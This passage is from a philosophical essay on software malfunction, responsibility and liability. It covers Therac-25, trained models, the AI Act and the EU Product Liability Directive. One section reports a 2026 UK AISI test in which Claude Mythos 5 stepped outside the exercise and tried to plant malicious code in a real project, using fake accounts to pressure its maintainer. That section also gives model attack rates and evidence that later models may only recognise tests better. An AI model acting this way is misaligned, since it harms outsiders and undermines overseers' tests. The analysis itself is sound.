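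The fault was in how the parts of the program shared information. One part set the beam, and another moved the equipment between the beam and the patient. If the operator changed the mode after the program had marked data entry as complete, the first part could keep the old settings while the second used the new ones. The software apparently never checked that their settings matched.

Entropic Thoughts is right that this fault was there all along, but it was hard to reproduce. After the first accident in Tyler, engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day without producing the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and eventually found that the error depended on the speed of editing. He needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist explained that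 the editing had to be fast.

When different clinics simulated the Therac-25 accident, they measured very different doses. Leveson and Turner explain that the software had set the beam's starting pulse rate differently on different machines. The case therefore resembles the *EVE Online* upgrade, in that the same mistake did more harm on some working machines than on others.

The claim that the design was sound is weaker. *Therac-25 software development and design* recounts that one person wrote the software over several years, and a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration complained of an apparent lack of documentation on its specifications. Without a documented design, it is hard to show that the code departed from a sound one. Leveson and Turner mention a coding error, but they consider it less important than the unsafe design of the software overall. They also note that the Therac-25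 was unusual in involving coding errors at all. If the objection fails even here, that does not refute it in general, since a programmer can miscode a sound algorithm.

The Therac-20, a related machine, contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the settings in unusual ways kept blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week. No patient was in danger, because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. This is strong evidence against self-containedness, at least where harm is concerned, because an engineer who had only the faulty code could not tell whether it would burn a patient or blow a fuse.

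Leveson later took a position between the two camps. In *The Therac-25* (2017) she agrees that hardware can fail while "the design itself doesn't fail". But she also lists the widespread belief that software doesn't fail as a form of overconfidence, because it leads engineers to remove hardware safeguards. The slogan in Entropic Thoughts is meant to have the opposite effect, by making engineers look for accidents in which nothing breaks. AECL showed the overconfidence Leveson describes when it wrote that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused a patient's strange burn in Yakima, Washington.

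### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about where software ends. For Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, a software token ends at the edge of an executable file. Knight Capital's switch, the size of a long integer and the hotel's earlier bookings are all outside the file, so they can always trace a difference in performance to something other than the token. De Haas and Houkes look at how people now make and run software, and find no self-contained unit that could determine the machine's behaviour.

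The 2015 paper also uses the word "implementation" in several senses, which is a problem because, according to De Haas and Houkes, the whole claim depends on it. Source code implements an algorithm, software tokens implement a program, and "physical implementation" means providing a computer with enough memory. Errors by compilers, installers and the people who configure servers fall between design errors and hardware faults. The paper's reply about compilers covers installers too, but not the operator who flips a switch.

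The sides also need to agree on what to compare. Primiero later co-wrote *The logic of identity and copy for computational artefacts* (2018), which addresses part of this problem. Thesis 1 holds if they compare identical files, but it is then nearly trivial. If they compare runs instead, the booking program that has been running for three weeks is a token that performs worse than others of its type, and restarting it is a repair.

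## What follows for failure and responsibility in AI

The 2015 paper does not discuss machine learning. Its account of software begins with people who decide what a program should do and write instructions for doing it. To make a machine-learning model, engineers instead write a training program that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large number of examples well. The finished model is a file that people can copy exactly, so Thesis 1 seems to cover it. But nobody wrote the numbers in the file, which makes it harder to say what a design error in it would be.

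### Is a bad translation an error?

In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor". It had picked this up from the way some Ukrainians wrote after Moscow annexed Crimea. Petricek's *Miscomputation in software* (2017), which cites the 2015 paper in a footnote, imagines a class arguing about whether this was an error. One pupil thinks it was not, because the system followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately. The first pupil dismisses that as a marketing slogan.

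The teacher suggests looking at how Google fixed the problem. A third pupil concludes that the program contained no mistake and had only received a bad input if Google just removed the offending text from the training data, but that the design was mistaken if Google had to change the algorithm.

A classmate rightly finds this suggestion strange, because engineers can often fix the same fault in either way, and a starter motor with missing teeth is broken whatever the mechanic does next. But the suggestion exposes a gap in Fresco and Primiero's categories, which have no obvious place for training data. The data is both an input to the training program and part of how people made the translator. The third pupil concludes that the data needs its own specification.

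### Models without a specification

Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, argue that what a trained model does depends much more on the data from which it learns than on its algorithms. "Curing" is their word for preparing this data, and self-driving cars are their main example. For instance, a network trained on street scenes would detect pedestrians, while the same kind of network trained on X-rays would detect fractures.

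Angius and Plebe also deny that a trained model implements a specification, at least on any existing account that derives an artefact's function from its makers' intentions. They conclude that one can assess such a model only for validity, not correctness, as scientists assess whether a simulation represents its subject well enough for their purposes.

If they are right, we have no standard for identifying a "design error" in a trained model. The plus sign in the faulty multiplication program is a mistake because the algorithm called for multiplication. A single number inside a neural network cannot be a mistake in that way, because no earlier document specifies what it should have been. Calling every failure of a trained model a design error would then tell us little more than that somebody made the model.

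This does not rule out malfunction in trained models. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a carmaker can still require its cars to stop for pedestrians. That requirement is a specification in the 2015 paper's sense, just as "to turn screws" is one for a screwdriver. The standard in Definition 1 is only what one may justifiably expect, and a car that overlooks one pedestrian in ten falls short of it. The paper's definitions therefore apply to machine learning better than its diagnosis does, because people can often tell that a trained model is failing at its function without being able to say which step of the design went wrong.

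### Correctness as agreement among users

In *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis that Primiero supervised at the University of Milan, Manganini agrees that a trained model lacks a functional specification but still attributes errors to it. The thesis treats the training data, the training program and the finished model as one system. Faulty data, such as incomplete records, is then a design error of the system. The finished model can also make a wrong prediction, or a right prediction for a bad reason. In one experiment, a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Definition 1 can handle this case too, since such a classifier will probably misclassify a wolf in a meadow.

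Manganini holds that a system is correct when the different requirements of its users converge, and counts its designer, developers, policymakers and end users among them. Suppose two traffic lights at a crossing must never both let cars through, and a small fault keeps both red for a few extra seconds. Pedestrians start to cross during the pause and find it useful, though the designer considers it a glitch. On this view the lights work correctly, because the specification never ruled out two red lights, and the designer may later rewrite it to include the pause.

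This explains how a standard can change after people have built a system, which the 2015 paper's fixed order of specification, algorithm and code does not. But it has a problem with trained models, because Manganini's general definition of an error is a behaviour that the specification explicitly disallows, and a trained model is supposed to have no functional specification. The thesis therefore adds two definitions for machine learning. A system errs if it badly approximates what its designer intended, or if its output conflicts with the end user's instructions. The designer's intentions are thus part of the standard again, though no longer all of it.

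It is also unclear what happens when the person whom a system harms is not one of its users.

### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

Such a case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the company's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world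 harm.

Applying the 2015 definitions requires choosing a type and a token. If the type is Mythos 5 and a token is one copy of the model, the copies are identical, but they can still behave differently on sound hardware because language models usually generate words partly at random. Thesis 1 can still hold, because one bad performance is not a dysfunction and every copy is equally likely to go wrong. If a token is a run, Thesis 2 is harder to defend. The model did not do this kind of harm in 34 runs, so those runs were "normal" tokens, and each of the other nine misfunctioned by Definition 3.

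It is harder to say whether the type as a whole meets Definition 4. An attack on a stranger's software is clearly a reason not to let a model work unsupervised on the internet, but the definition also requires the side effect to be typical and a comparable type to be free of it. It is less clear whether such conduct was typical, since it happened in about a fifth of the runs, under conditions that ordinary customers would not meet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes UK AISI's admission that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

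The best evidence on comparable types comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's follow-up report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). They ran two kinds of experiment on a simulated internet. In the first, they returned models to the point just before the attack and let them continue. In the second, they put eight models through 100 new scenarios and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider. They also looked at the reasons models gave for holding back.

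| Model | Kept attacking in replays of the incident | Tried to deliver an attack in the new scenarios | Main reason for holding back in the new scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
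| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | Left out | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The new scenarios seem to provide what Definition 4 requires, since Anthropic's later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, hardly ever attacked. The replays are less encouraging, because only Opus 5.5 stopped. A low rate also does not always indicate a better type. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, but mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. Similarly, an oven that leaves the floor undamaged because it barely heats up does not show that a working oven could avoid the damage.

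The later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the new scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the later models behave better or only recognise tests better. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test still has the side effect in ordinary use, so it could not serve as the sound type in the comparison.

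Under the wording of Definition 4, Mythos 5 probably misfunctions as a type, because a comparable model need only be possible "in principle" and nothing suggests that a model must attack strangers to be good at hacking. If the definition requires an alternative that people can actually get, Opus 5.5 is the best candidate, and the evidence for it is promising but unsettled.

### Misfunction or dysfunction?

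Whether the attack was a side effect is also debatable. The heat of the Olympus camera did nothing to help it take pictures, whereas Mythos 5 attacked the project to complete its task. One could instead count staying within the limits of the exercise as part of the model's function. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes this approach when it defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people have given it. By that standard, the model was unreliable at its function, which is closer to dysfunction.

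One of the replays supports this second description. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack. The model obeyed in 22 of 25 samples but attacked in the other three, even though the specification now included the limit.

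Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training put too much weight on completing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the fault resembles a design error because every copy has it from the start. But nobody can point to where someone wrote it, as they could with the mistyped plus sign.

### "Malfunction" in AI policy

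Policymakers use the word "malfunction" much more freely than the 2015 paper does. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its section on malfunctions covers reliability challenges, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Reliability challenges are close to what the paper calls dysfunction. Loss of control fits neither of the paper's terms neatly, because a system could escape control while doing its assigned task well.

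The 2025 edition used the same category, with bias as an additional heading, and said that malfunctions could cause "unintended harm" even when users meant no harm. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that this leaves unclear whose intentions matter. A layperson who uses a chatbot may be unable to notice a fault. But once a kind of malfunction is known to occur, developers can foresee it and should be responsible for preventing it. Calling the harm "unintended" then risks shifting responsibility to users who could not have prevented it.

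The objection does not depend on whether software can malfunction in the strict sense. A design error that developers know about is as foreseeable as a part that wears out. The objection also applies to the Mythos 5 case. UK AISI may not have expected the attack in July, but anyone who repeats the test with the same model and an open connection can now foresee one.

Dobbe also warns against equating reliability with safety. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still endanger people if an agency uses it to persecute them, and pilots fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong. The people affected would therefore learn little about their safety from knowing whether the software dysfunctions.

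The EU's AI Act uses the word in its definition of a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), this is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
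- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "malfunctioning", but this matters little because "incident" also covers events that a philosopher might refuse to call malfunctions. Whether an event qualifies depends more on its results. The attack by Mythos 5 probably would not have qualified because it failed, but the same behaviour might have qualified if the maintainer had been less careful.

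### "Bugs" as an excuse

According to the 2015 paper, the designer is responsible. One advantage of this answer is that nobody can escape blame by saying "the software malfunctioned". Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) worry about the same kind of escape in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They build on a 1996 article by their co-author, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which described four barriers to accountability in computing. One is the habit of blaming the computer. Another is the word "bug", which makes errors sound like natural hazards that no programmer could have prevented.

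Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. Suppose developers expect a system for detecting skin cancer to be right 94% of the time. When it misses a tumour, they can say they expected some errors. If its accuracy later falls well below 94%, they may call that a bug too, even when the cause was their own negligence or a change in the patients.

A developer who calls an error inevitable is claiming that the harm fails the 2015 paper's test of avoidability, as if the model were a petrol car with no clean alternative. One can check this claim by looking for a comparable system that does not make the error. The fact that some errors are inevitable does not show that a particular error was. Manganini cites a theorem that all classification methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible set of data, but a hospital needs a model only for its actual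 patients, and one model can be much better for them than another.

The result of the test also changes with technology. Cooper and colleagues point out that new tools can turn an inevitable bug into a sloppy one, just as clean cars might turn pollution into a misfunction. They add that the change can go the other way. If an office replaces a simple program with a trained model, errors that used to look careless may start to look statistical. In that case, the old program is an obvious comparison, and the office could have kept it.

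The designer of a trained model is also harder to identify than the designer of the *EVE Online* upgrade. Cooper and colleagues describe how different groups define the task, collect the data, choose a type of model, train it, select the best version and monitor it in use. Many of these groups start from a model that another company trained for general purposes. This supports de Haas and Houkes' point that many people contribute to how software behaves. Manganini agrees but complains that their treatment of *EVE Online* only moves the blame to other engineers, at Microsoft.

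The people who set up a system can matter as much as those who made it. UK AISI chose to connect Mythos 5 to the internet. In four separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed, testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's engineers designed the model, but they were not the only people who could have prevented what followed.

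### Defective software in EU law

Cooper and colleagues observe that a society can make people answer for a harm they did not directly cause, for example because they can explain it or afford to pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, does something similar. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

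The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. It excludes source code by itself, which it treats as information. This is nearly the paper's distinction between a program and executable software.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Definition 1 has similar wording, "justifiably expect", but it refers to what one may expect of a particular type. The directive's standard is the safety the public may expect, so every copy of a program can be defective at once. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

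The word "malfunction" appears in the rules on evidence. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. A malfunction here is a visible sign of a defect, which may well be a design error. Lawyers can therefore speak of malfunctioning software without contradicting Floridi, Fresco and Primiero about the cause of the malfunction.

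The directive differs from Definition 4 in how it treats better alternatives. Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. A safer successor to Mythos 5 would therefore not by itself make the older model defective, although it might help to show the level of safety that people could expect.

The directive also differs from the paper on who is responsible. The manufacturer is liable without any proof of fault, so the victim need not find out which engineer made the mistake. The maker of a faulty component can also be liable, as can a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect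 probably arose after the product's release, but not if the cause was a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, within its control. It is also not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

These rules cover death, injury, damage to property unless it is used solely for work, and loss of data that is not used for work at all. A player who permanently lost private files to a game's faulty upgrade could now have a claim, but Knight Capital could not have used the directive to recover its trading losses. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so someone denied a loan because of a biased model would have to rely on other laws.
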